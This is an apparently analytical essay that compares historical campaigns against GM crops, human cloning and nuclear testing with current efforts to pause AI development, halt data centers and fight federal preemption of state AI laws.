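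The two explanations are more compatible than the paper's argument suggests. Because the coalition was so broad, many governments still faced opposition at home after 2003, and the voting rules allowed those governments to keep the issue open. A movement as broad as Europe's might have achieved much less under a government that could outvote it.

### Letting each country refuse

EU governments that disagreed about a GM crop could still agree to let each other ban it. In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to lift bans that Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg had imposed on eight approved GM products. The ministers rejected all eight proposals. According to a Commission statement printed in Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005), this was the first time a qualified majority had voted against the Commission on a GM proposal.

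Ten years later the EU turned this practice into law. A 2015 directive let member states ban the growing of approved GM crops for reasons other than risk, such as land-use planning, farm policy or the effect on rural incomes. Seventeen countries and four regions used the new right that year. A government that wanted to protect small farms could now say so openly instead of having to find a danger that the EU's scientists had missed.

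The right covered growing GM crops but not eating them. The European Parliament rejected a similar plan for imports, and European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of GM soy from the Americas. As a result, people concerned mainly about the European countryside got most of what they wanted, while those worried about patents or about industrial farming elsewhere got little.

The governments had stopped only approvals for sale, but the halt also affected research. Companies and universities ran 264 field trials of GM plants in the EU in 1997 and 56 in 2002. Activists had destroyed some trials, and companies had less reason to test crops they might never be allowed to sell. Researchers also use field trials to learn how a modified plant behaves outdoors, so a moratorium can suppress safety research too.

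### How long a blunt category lasts

European law defined a GM organism mainly by how it was made. Breeders had long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the 2001 directive exempted their plants. Scientists then developed gene editing, which can make a small change at a chosen place in a plant's DNA, sometimes one that could have arisen by chance. The Confédération Paysanne and other groups brought a case, and in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with the newer mutation techniques came under the full GM rules.

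The EU took another eight years to change the category. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, saying that the 2001 law no longer reflected the science. Parliament approved them on June 17, 2026, and they entered into force that July. They will not apply until July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling.

According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the regulation divides gene-edited plants into two groups. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most of the GM rules. Plants with larger or more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorization and labels, and member states may ban their cultivation.

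Several parts of the regulation address the old coalition's other complaints. The lightly regulated group excludes any plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide, however small the change to its DNA. These were the main traits of the GM crops that Europeans protested against in the 1990s. Organic farmers may not use gene-edited plants of either kind. Suppliers must label bags of lightly regulated seed so that farmers can avoid it, but the food sold to shoppers will generally have no such label.

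A dispute over patents almost stopped the regulation, even though the law mainly concerned risk. Bosse (2026), in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*, reports that Parliament voted in 2024 to make gene-edited plants unpatentable. Negotiators replaced this with a duty to disclose patents and a promise that the Commission would study their effects within a year. In the weeks before the final vote, members from several parties tried to restore the restrictions and failed. They were continuing a campaign against patented life that had begun forty years earlier. Opponents complained in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

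The old category also still applies outside plant breeding. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform provides no route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

A blunt category can therefore remain long after the knowledge behind it is out of date, because anyone who wants to change it has to reopen every grievance at once. This should worry people who want to halt large AI training runs. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations also describes how a model was made, and may become a poor guide to what the model can do. If AI companies learned to train dangerous models with less computation, a halt based on this number would miss them, and a coalition that had agreed only on the number might struggle to agree on a better one.

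### GM protests as a model for pausing AI

In 2023 Charlie Harrison studied whether protesters could bring about a pause in American AI development the way Europeans had stopped GM approvals. *Efficacy of AI Activism* covers a range of campaigns, and Harrison spent two to four hours on each. The companion study of GM protests was more thorough, drawing on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, but Harrison spent only about ten more hours on lessons for AI. Harrison had also taken part in AI protests.

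Harrison found the speed of the change somewhat encouraging. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The protests that attracted press coverage were often small. Unrelated events, such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, seem to have made people more worried about GM crops. Campaigners also persuaded supermarkets to drop GM ingredients from 1998, which suggested to politicians that shoppers didn't want them.

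The study recommended an alliance with artists, whose copyright lawsuits could make frontier models harder to train. It expressed more doubt about groups that campaign against biased algorithms, because some of these groups saw talk of extinction as a distraction. Harrison thought a large movement whose members distrusted each other might do worse than a smaller one.

Harrison nonetheless expected an AI pause to be hard to win soon, mainly because no party or leading politician supported one, whereas GM protesters had had allies in government, including Green ministers. Boycotts also looked less promising against AI companies, which were willing to lose money for years and gave many of their products away. Unlike AI, GM crops also had little military value.

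Some of this is out of date. Harrison judged in 2023 that AI companies were probably lobbying less than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s. By spring 2026 the industry had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees that target its critics, according to the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*. AI's critics have also gained allies in Congress, including Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

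European governments could stop GM crops by refusing permission, but American law gives no group of states a similar veto over an AI model. This may be the biggest difference between the two cases, though the study gives it less weight than others. Congress would have to pass a law to halt training, so deadlock would favor opponents of a halt. If ARI is right that the federal executive has been preventing the release of some frontier models, the executive might be able to impose a halt without Congress. Campaigners would then have to persuade a president who has promised to keep America dominant in AI.

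A reader of the study also called Europe's restrictions a mistake, and Harrison agreed that Europe had overregulated GM crops. Major scientific reviews have found that approved GM foods are no riskier to eat than conventional ones. The coalition's most famous victory therefore gave shoppers better information but otherwise brought only modest safety benefits. Although it is strong evidence that a broad movement can stop a technology, it gives little reason to expect such a movement to choose the right target.

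### Data centers

American campaigners can block data centers through local officials. A developer needs zoning approval, a grid connection and usually a water supply, so officials can stop a project by refusing permission. This is probably why moratoriums have spread for data centers but not for AI models.

The local moratoriums are usually short. Howell Township's was for six months. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after residents learned that an undisclosed company wanted to build near the city's water wells. These two were due to expire in May and August 2026 unless officials renewed them. Local governments commonly use such halts to gain time to write zoning rules, and longer ones are more likely to face legal challenges from landowners.

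Statewide halts have been harder to enact. Legislators in New York, Georgia, Oklahoma and other states proposed them in early 2026. In April, Maine's legislature passed a halt until November 2027 on data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that hoped the project would bring jobs.

The campaigners' reasons are mostly local. In the New York Times article the Miami Herald carried, Bart and Amy Snyder, who farm in Wolcott, Indiana, said they hadn't known what a data center was until they learned officials had approved one 300 yards from their home. It would use more than 4 million gallons of water a day, and Bart feared for the pond where he fishes for bass. He sued to stop the project and paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it. The Snyders are Republicans who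 support President Trump, but Bart was happy to work with anyone who opposed data centers.

Elsewhere people object to higher electricity bills, noise, lost farmland, or tax breaks for buildings that employ few people once construction ends. Some also fear AI itself. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would connect both kinds of complaint by halting construction until Congress passed a broad AI law. It resembles the 1999 European declaration in this respect, except that Congress would have to pass both the halt and the rules.

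The opponents include technology companies, landowners who want to sell, local governments that want the tax revenue, and many construction unions. Industry leaders have tended to dismiss the campaigners as doomers or as people who don't want anything built near them. The Trump administration has made some effort to address the complaint about bills. It issued a proclamation that technology companies must pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure their data centers need, but this does nothing for people like the Snyders.

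### Whether data-center halts reduce frontier risk

A local halt can reduce the danger from frontier models only if it reduces the computing power available to their developers. Companies can often build somewhere else, as the developer in Matthews, North Carolina, tried to do. Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 to save land and energy, and resumed on stricter terms in 2022. During the pause, developers began building on a large scale in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia.

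A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how short the delay from halts could be. Suppose that the computing power available for AI doubles every year and that halts remove a fraction *f* of it. Developers then reach any given level of computing power log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) years later than they otherwise would. If halts block a tenth of all capacity and developers rebuild four-fifths of it elsewhere, *f* is 0.02 and the delay is about 11 days. If they rebuild none of it, the delay is about eight weeks.

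The real delay could be longer if sites with enough electricity are scarce, since a developer might then wait years for another one. It could also be shorter for the most dangerous models, because a company short of computing power might well protect the training of its best model and offer less to ordinary customers. It can also put newer chips into its existing buildings. A national halt would be harder to escape, but companies could still build abroad.

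Europe's restrictions on GM crops had more influence on foreign producers because they covered sales. American maize exports to the EU fell from $400 million in 1996 to $15 million in 1999, partly because American farmers were growing varieties that Europe had not approved. Most of this fall came before the June 1999 declaration, so slow approvals had already caused much of it. Buyers turned to Argentina and Brazil, and for years Argentina avoided approving GM varieties that Europe had not accepted. By contrast, a county that refuses a data center cannot control which models its residents use, because those models can run in another state.

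Data-center campaigns may still help safety advocates indirectly. They bring in people who had never been active in politics and show officials that supporting the industry can lose them votes. Companies that keep losing local permits might also accept stricter national rules in exchange for easier construction. But they could just as easily offer cheaper electricity and better water recycling instead, which would satisfy most of the campaigners without making any model safer. Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands stopped opposing GM crops once they got labeling, and a county that has solved its water problem has even less reason to keep fighting over AI.

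## When the result is stalemate

European governments could stop GM crops by withholding permission, but the US Congress had to pass a law to stop human cloning. It failed to do so between 1997 and 2006, although nearly all its members said they wanted to ban the cloning of babies. They disagreed about whether the ban should also cover cloned embryos in laboratories, and each side could block the other's bill.

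### Two bills against cloning

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had replaced the nucleus of a sheep's egg with one from an adult sheep's mammary cell and put the resulting embryo into a surrogate mother. It took them 277 attempts to get one lamb.

Doctors might one day use this method to produce a child, which is called *reproductive cloning*. In *research cloning*, scientists would grow a cloned human embryo for a few days and then take stem cells from it, destroying it. They hoped to use these cells to treat diabetes, Parkinson's disease and other illnesses.

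In a poll taken soon after the announcement, 89% of Americans thought human cloning was morally unacceptable, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Lobbying, old-time politics block legislation on human cloning* (2001). President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning that March, but his order did not affect private work. In January 1998, a Chicago physicist named Richard Seed said he would open clinics to clone people, and senators hurried to introduce two rival bills.

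Republicans Christopher Bond, Bill Frist and Trent Lott wanted to ban the creation of any cloned human embryo. Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy wanted to ban only implanting one in a woman's uterus. Anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives supported the total ban, while the biotechnology industry and medical researchers preferred the narrower one. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* reports that no other groups lobbied visibly. (The center later campaigned for restrictions itself.)

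Lott, the majority leader, brought the total ban to the floor within days and without a hearing. Feinstein led a filibuster, a refusal to end debate that takes 60 votes to overcome. Republican senator Strom Thurmond read a letter warning that the bill could hold up treatments for diabetes, and he voted against proceeding, Seachrist reported. The total ban got only 42 votes. The Feinstein-Kennedy bill then died in committee.

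| Chamber and year | Total ban | Reproductive ban only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate, 1998 | Blocked, 42–54 | No vote |
| House, 2001 | Passed, 265–162 | Failed, 178–249 |
| Senate, 2002 | No vote | No vote |
| House, 2003 | Passed, 241–155 | Failed, 174–231 |
| House, 2007 | No vote | Failed, 204–213 |

The 2001 House figures come from *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don’t lock it just yet*, the 2003 figures from BioCentury's *House passes cloning ban*, and the 2007 figures from The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

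### Feminists and environmentalists join the total ban

By 2001 supporters of a total ban had become a broad coalition. National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001) described the new members' reasons. Environmental groups thought that human cloning would encourage more engineering of plants and animals. Social justice advocates worried that rich parents would buy genetic advantages for their children. Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, warned that poor women might take fertility drugs to sell their eggs to researchers, according to CBS News' *Call To Ban Human Cloning*. Andrew Imparato, who led an association of disabled Americans, feared a market for "designer babies" in which people would value disabled children less.

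The anti-abortion groups wanted a permanent ban on both kinds of cloning because they believed an embryo deserves the same protection as any other human being. Many of the new allies supported abortion rights and did not object on those grounds. They wanted a permanent ban on reproductive cloning but only a moratorium on research cloning. Norsigian suggested a five-year moratorium. The Center for Genetics and Society collected about 100 signatures for one with no fixed end, to give scientists time to look for alternatives.

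National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) reports that these allies had only a handful of lobbyists but won over almost 20 House Democrats who favored abortion rights. The Center for Genetics and Society counted 12. Even if 20 such Democrats had voted against the 2001 bill instead of for it, the House would have passed it 245 to 182.

The allies could help more in the Senate. In early 2002, anti-abortion groups made themselves less visible so that environmentalists and feminists could approach liberal Democrats. By late March, the total ban and the narrower bill were each only a few votes short of a majority. The total ban had clearly gained support since 1998, but the allies weren't the only reason. Two teams had announced plans to clone people, and the new president, George W. Bush, supported the ban.

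The same two bills had already blocked each other in 1998, before the new allies arrived, so the coalition's breadth doesn't explain the stalemate. The new allies brought the total ban closer to a majority, but it still fell short of 60 votes, and they didn't make the bill more acceptable to medical researchers.

### Three options

The next table ranks the options as the main groups seemed to see them, with 1 as the best. The last column shows what the industry's critics suspected.

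| Option | Anti-abortion groups | Patient and research groups | Biotechnology industry, according to critics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total ban | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reproductive ban only | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No law | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The anti-abortion groups and the patient groups both wanted a law, but each preferred no law to the other's bill. If each side can block the other's bill, no law passes, even though both sides condemn that outcome. The research side needed only 41 senators to stop a total ban. The anti-abortion side could stop the narrower bill in the House and could also count on Bush to oppose it.

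People who opposed all cloning rejected a ban that would let scientists create cloned embryos but forbid anyone to implant them, because the embryos could then only be frozen or destroyed. The National Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group, called such a ban "far worse than no legislation at all" in its letter *NRLC Urges Senators to Oppose S. 2439* (2002), because federal agents would have to make sure that no cloned embryo survived.

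In 2001, Representative Brian Kerns tried to write a bill that avoided this objection. It would have banned cloning an embryo with the intention of implanting it, so the law would never have required anyone to destroy one. But scientists could still have destroyed embryos for research, and Congress did not pass his bill either.

Vote trading works best when each side can give way on something it cares little about, but here each would have had to give way on the point it cared about most. Congress could still pass measures that both sides preferred to nothing. In July 2006 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to ban soliciting or accepting tissue from human fetuses conceived to provide it, and Bush signed the bill. Two years earlier, Congress had barred the Patent Office from spending money on patents for human organisms, as the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* recounts.

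### Whether the groups meant it

Stalemate can also happen because nobody tries very hard to pass a law, and there is some evidence that this happened in 1998. The industry's trade group, the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), praised the Feinstein-Kennedy bill but made no effort to get it passed once the total ban had failed. Joe Pierle, who helped draft the Republican bill, told the Center for Public Integrity that his side had asked the industry for advice more than once and received no constructive proposal. Richard Doerflinger, a lobbyist for the Catholic bishops, thought the Democrats' bill existed mainly to defeat the Republican one. In 1999 BIO gave Feinstein an award, partly for helping to defeat "hastily drafted anti-cloning legislation".

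Pierle and Doerflinger were on the losing side, so they had reason to blame the industry. Feinstein's office said it had the votes and blamed the leaders of the committee, which Republicans controlled. Industry lobbying might have made little difference to those leaders. Kennedy, who had sponsored the narrower bill, also told the Senate there was no urgent need to act because nobody could yet clone a human being.

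Research groups made more effort later. By 2002 about 70 associations, companies and universities had formed the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research, and actors such as Christopher Reeve and Kevin Kline supported its cause. One member, the Alliance for Aging Research, backed the narrower ban in *Alliance Urges Congress to Act Quickly on the Passage of Cloning Bill* (2003). When the House passed the total ban three weeks later, the coalition's president said in *Patient, Medical Research Groups Express Disappointment with House Vote* (2003) that the result would be no ban on reproductive cloning. He evidently preferred that to a total ban, because he also said he was grateful for senators who would block the bill.

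A group may bluff by publicly claiming it would rather have nothing, in order to get a better offer. But the anti-abortion groups refused the narrower ban for years. They opposed it again in 2007, when Democrats controlled the House, and it lost by nine votes. Bush had threatened a veto in *Statement of Administration Policy* (2007). The groups' rankings therefore explain the later stalemate well. Weak effort explains more of what happened in 1998, but it may have had a similar cause, because an industry whose first choice was no law had little reason to work for one.

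### Who gets the last vote

Some senators ranked the options differently from the groups that lobbied them. In June 2002 the Democratic majority leader, Tom Daschle, offered to hold a vote on the total ban on cloning, followed by a vote on the narrower ban. Sam Brownback, the total ban's sponsor, refused because of the order. He explained in the Senate debate (Congressional Record, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, 2002) that many senators wanted to do something about cloning, so if his bill failed, some of its supporters would settle for the narrower ban.

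A hypothetical example shows why the order of the votes mattered so much. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes, and 50 senators prefer the total ban while 50 prefer the narrower one. On each side, 12 would accept the other bill if their own had already failed. The bill voted on first would get 50 votes and fail, and the second would then get 62 and pass.

| Order | First vote | Second vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
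| Total ban first | Total ban fails with 50 | Narrower ban passes with 62 |
| Narrower ban first | Narrower ban fails with 50 | Total ban passes with 62 |

Whichever bill is voted on last wins, so neither side will agree to let its bill go first. Daschle also had more to lose from the order. If the Senate had passed the total ban, Bush could soon have signed it, because the House had already approved the same measure. The narrower ban would still have needed approval from the House and the president.

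Brownback offered to accept Daschle's order if senators could propose amendments to the narrower bill. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* reported that Daschle refused, and neither bill came to a vote. The stalemate occurred even though a minority of senators would have accepted the other side's bill rather than no law. Their willingness to compromise made the timetable worth fighting over. Lobby groups can discourage such compromises. The National Right to Life Committee warned senators that it would publicly count any vote for the narrower bill, even a procedural one, as a vote for "human embryo farms".

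### A moratorium as a compromise

A temporary halt to all cloning looked like a natural compromise, especially since the feminists and environmentalists already wanted one on research cloning. Brownback asked for a six-month moratorium in November 2001. Republicans attached it to a bill on railroad pensions, along with a plan to drill for oil in Alaska's Arctic wildlife refuge. Senator Rick Santorum said the combination was meant to "pick up supporters" of both ideas, according to California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*. The Senate voted 94 to 1 against forcing a decision on the combined proposal. In June 2002 Brownback considered proposing a two-year moratorium instead.

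In July, Bush's advisory council on bioethics voted 10 to 7 to recommend a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Two of the ten had no ethical objection to such research but wanted more time for discussion. Moratoriums often attract mixed majorities like this one.

Medical researchers still opposed the four-year moratorium. Their coalition said a moratorium amounted to a ban, and a federation of biology societies told senators that delaying research that might help so many people would be immoral. The federation also said that no scientific finding could settle the dispute because it was a moral one, BioWorld reported. Europe's governments had tied their halt on GM crops to labeling and tracing rules that officials could write, but four years of waiting would not settle for Americans whether an embryo was a person.

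### The United Nations declaration

Diplomats had the same argument at the United Nations, where governments began discussing a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. All of them agreed that reproductive cloning was wrong, but the United States and Costa Rica spent three years pressing for a treaty that also banned research cloning. Countries that wanted a total ban always had more votes than their opponents but never enough for a binding worldwide treaty, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005).

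In March 2005 the General Assembly instead approved a non-binding declaration that called on countries to prohibit all human cloning that was "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2005). Britain, which allowed research cloning, voted against the declaration and said it would make no difference to British scientists (Progress Educational Trust, *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*).

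The talks support the explanation based on rankings. The United Nations had no filibuster, and governments had spent years trying to agree, so neither Senate procedure nor the biotechnology industry's lack of enthusiasm can fully explain the American failure. A bigger majority would not have solved the problem either, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it.

### Recombinant DNA

Congress had reached a less damaging stalemate in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. People feared that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for the scientists it funded. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines and most industries chose to comply, according to *The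 NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), but private companies could legally ignore them.

Local politicians wanted more control. Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend some experiments while an eight-member citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the risks. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the city council let the work resume in February 1977 under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

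The obvious next step was to apply the guidelines to everyone. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a House bill that would have done this for two years. The bill was a targeted safety rule that would have closed a clear gap using text that already existed. Yet members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

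Federal preemption was one obstacle. By June 1978 the House had a bill that would strongly limit local rules, but Kennedy, the Senate bill's sponsor, insisted that cities be allowed to set stricter rules than the federal government. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* suggested that his position was one reason for the legislative confusion.

The other obstacle was that scientists became less worried. By April 1977, several of the researchers who had first proposed restrictions thought they had greatly overstated the danger. That June, 137 people at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. These details come from Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which was hostile to regulation. But the NIH also came to think its first rules were too strict and relaxed them over the following years.

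The guidelines were easier to revise than a statute would have been, as the EU's slow revision of its GM law suggests, although the House bill would have expired after two years. When Congress failed to pass a law, the public therefore still had rules that addressed the feared hazard, covered most of the research and could change with the evidence. The main loss was that private companies had no legal duty to follow them.

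### What the fallback left uncontrolled

The fallback on cloning was weaker and less certain. Since 1996, Congress had barred federal health money for research that destroyed embryos. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also claimed authority over reproductive cloning. Anyone who wanted to try it would need the agency's permission, which the agency said it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. In 2001 the FDA investigated a West Virginia laboratory belonging to Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect. The laboratory closed soon afterward.

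Some legal scholars doubted that the FDA had this power, because it depended on treating a cloned embryo as a drug. The agency was also limited to considering safety and effectiveness, so it would have no clear reason to refuse permission if cloning became safe, whatever the public's moral objections.

States filled part of the gap. By April 2006, thirteen had banned reproductive cloning, and six of those had also banned research cloning. California and New Jersey explicitly allowed research cloning. Each side could pass laws in some states because it had enough support there to win without the other.

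The stalemate hurt some groups more than others. It did little harm to people who feared the birth of cloned children, since nobody is known to have produced one, probably more because cloning is difficult than because of the FDA. Clonaid announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never offered proof. The stalemate was much worse for anti-abortion groups, because private laboratories could still create and destroy cloned embryos. In 2013, scientists in Oregon, a state with no cloning law, obtained stem cells from such embryos.

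A good fallback also makes stalemate more likely, because the protections that make it safer to have no law give legislators less reason to compromise. In the 1998 debate, one senator argued against rushing because scientists were already observing a voluntary moratorium and the FDA had stepped in to prevent human cloning (Congressional Record, 1998). Years later, BIO was still using the FDA's authority as a reason not to legislate.

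AI safety advocates could face this problem if Congress deadlocks, as it has over self-driving vehicles and as Britain's government has over its promised AI bill. State laws would remain in force, but they only partly resemble the NIH guidelines. The NIH wrote the safety standards itself and could stop funding a laboratory that broke them, while California lets each AI developer set its own standard. A technical obstacle also protected the public from reproductive cloning, but AI developers face no such obstacle, and their models keep becoming more capable while legislators argue. Advocates therefore have more to lose from a stalemate than the opponents of reproductive cloning did, and more reason to find out early whether a coalition partner would prefer no law to one that omits its own demand.

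## How a concession to some members splits a coalition

Opponents who can't defeat a broad coalition have good reason to offer some of its members a concession that meets only those members' demand. Those members may then have to choose between accepting the offer and staying in the coalition. Opponents will usually approach the members who bring the most votes for the smallest concession, or whose demand is so popular that the opponents would probably have to grant it eventually. If those members accept, the others lose much of their support while their own complaints remain unresolved.

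In an invented example, AI companies want Congress to override state AI laws. The bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. At first 48 oppose it, each because of one group in the coalition.

| Group | Senators it brings | Cost to the companies of satisfying it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child-safety groups | 20 | 4 |
| Performers | 8 | 1 |
| Unions | 15 | 10 |
| Safety advocates | 5 | 6 |

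The companies only need to satisfy the performers. Eight senators then change sides, leaving 40 opponents, and the bill passes. The child-safety groups get nothing, although they brought more senators than any other group.

Now suppose that six of the performers' eight senators also care about child safety. An offer to the performers would win over only two senators and leave 46 opponents. The cheapest successful offer would be to the child-safety groups, at a cost of 4 instead of 1. A broad coalition is therefore harder to split if the same legislators care about several of its complaints. If each group brings its own legislators, a broader coalition gives the other side more groups it could try to win over.

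The members most at risk of being left out of a deal are those who bring few votes and whose demand is hard to meet, especially if the deal would also remove a protection they already have. Safety advocates are at risk because they are few and many of their existing protections are state laws that a federal deal could remove. But their demand may be easier to meet than the table suggests, since a testing rule would apply to only a handful of companies, some of which already ask for federal rules. Opponents might then satisfy the safety advocates and leave out the unions.

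### The test ban and Vermont's food labels

The nuclear test ban of 1963 had an effect similar to splitting a movement, though nobody designed it to do that. Public concern about testing grew after an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In St. Louis, researchers collected children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that reached children through milk. Many parents mainly wanted the fallout to stop. Pacifists and many scientists also wanted to end the arms race and saw a complete test ban as the first step.

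American, Soviet and British ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries could still test underground if no radioactive debris crossed their borders. To win over military leaders and doubtful senators, President Kennedy promised a vigorous program of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

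The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty gave parents worried about fallout most of what they wanted, although France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did much less for people who wanted to end the arms race, and their movement shrank. The historian Paul Boyer reported that 64% of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. The treaty was only one possible cause, and the Vietnam War soon drew many of the remaining activists away.

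The governments had tried to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Many campaigners supported the partial treaty as the best they could get. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990. Countries adopted a complete ban in 1996, 33 years after the partial one. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

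Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified (GM) food is a closer precedent for AI, because Congress replaced the state rule with a weaker federal one. From July 1, 2016, most packaged GM food sold in Vermont had to carry words such as "produced with genetic engineering". Food companies wanted Congress to override the law, but in March 2016 the Senate blocked a bill to make labels voluntary. Debbie Stabenow, the senior Democrat on the agriculture committee, then negotiated a compromise with its Republican chairman, Pat Roberts.

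President Obama signed the resulting law on July 29, and it immediately overrode Vermont's. Companies nationwide would have to disclose GM ingredients, but could do so with a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. The law set no fines. It also let companies sell certified organic food as "non-GMO" without further proof. The main organic trade association supported the bill, while many consumer campaigners fought it.

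The federal labels became compulsory only in 2022. The Agriculture Department chose the less familiar word "bioengineered" and exempted highly refined ingredients with no detectable modified DNA, such as many sugars and oils. In October 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the department was wrong to exempt them. The federal law gave shoppers outside Vermont a right to some information, but it ended Vermont's clear label after four weeks.

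### Preemption with exceptions for children and performers

House Republicans began the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws in May 2025 without offering any concessions. They put a ten-year ban on enforcing most of those laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal money. According to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025), his first version would have denied states that regulated AI access to a $42 billion broadband fund. A later version applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Opponents doubted that this was much of a concession. Senator Maria Cantwell argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that the commerce secretary could still force states to take the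 new money and accept the ban with it.

Cruz needed the support of other Republicans, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had long campaigned for children's safety online. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban to five years and listed exceptions for both causes. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the deal and credited Blackburn with winning specific concessions.

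The exceptions probably protected very little. That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the compromise protected a state law only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. The condition could also be read more narrowly, as applying only to the last item on the list, the common law (rules made by judges, such as those on negligence), but Arnold and Bullock thought the comma before the condition made this reading unlikely. Even if a court accepted the narrower reading, companies could still tie up state laws in litigation.

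The intended beneficiaries rejected the compromise. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* contains statements from more than twenty opponents. Songwriters said the deal was still far too friendly to the technology industry. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had written the text without its input. In a letter, more than 130 organizations repeated the legal objection that laws written for AI burden AI by design. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, considered the compromise worse than the original in one respect, because it could stop people from using even long-standing common law against AI companies.

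Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. In a statement quoted by Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said the text was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She also said Congress would have to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and a privacy law before overriding state laws. She and Cantwell then proposed an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1.

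The 99-1 vote makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. Cruz himself had given up and urged senators to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Republicans held 53 seats, so if all the Democrats voted to remove the ban, they needed only four Republicans. The result therefore depended on a few senators like Blackburn. But the ban had also been losing support among legislators and advocacy groups since May, according to Gross's *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (2025).

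### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). More than 290 state legislators had written to Congress opposing the plan, and unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers had also sent letters. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie credited this coalition for keeping preemption out of the bill, although he was writing for ARI, which had campaigned against the plan.

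Trump then acted without Congress. In his December 11 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws and to deny some broadband money to the states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

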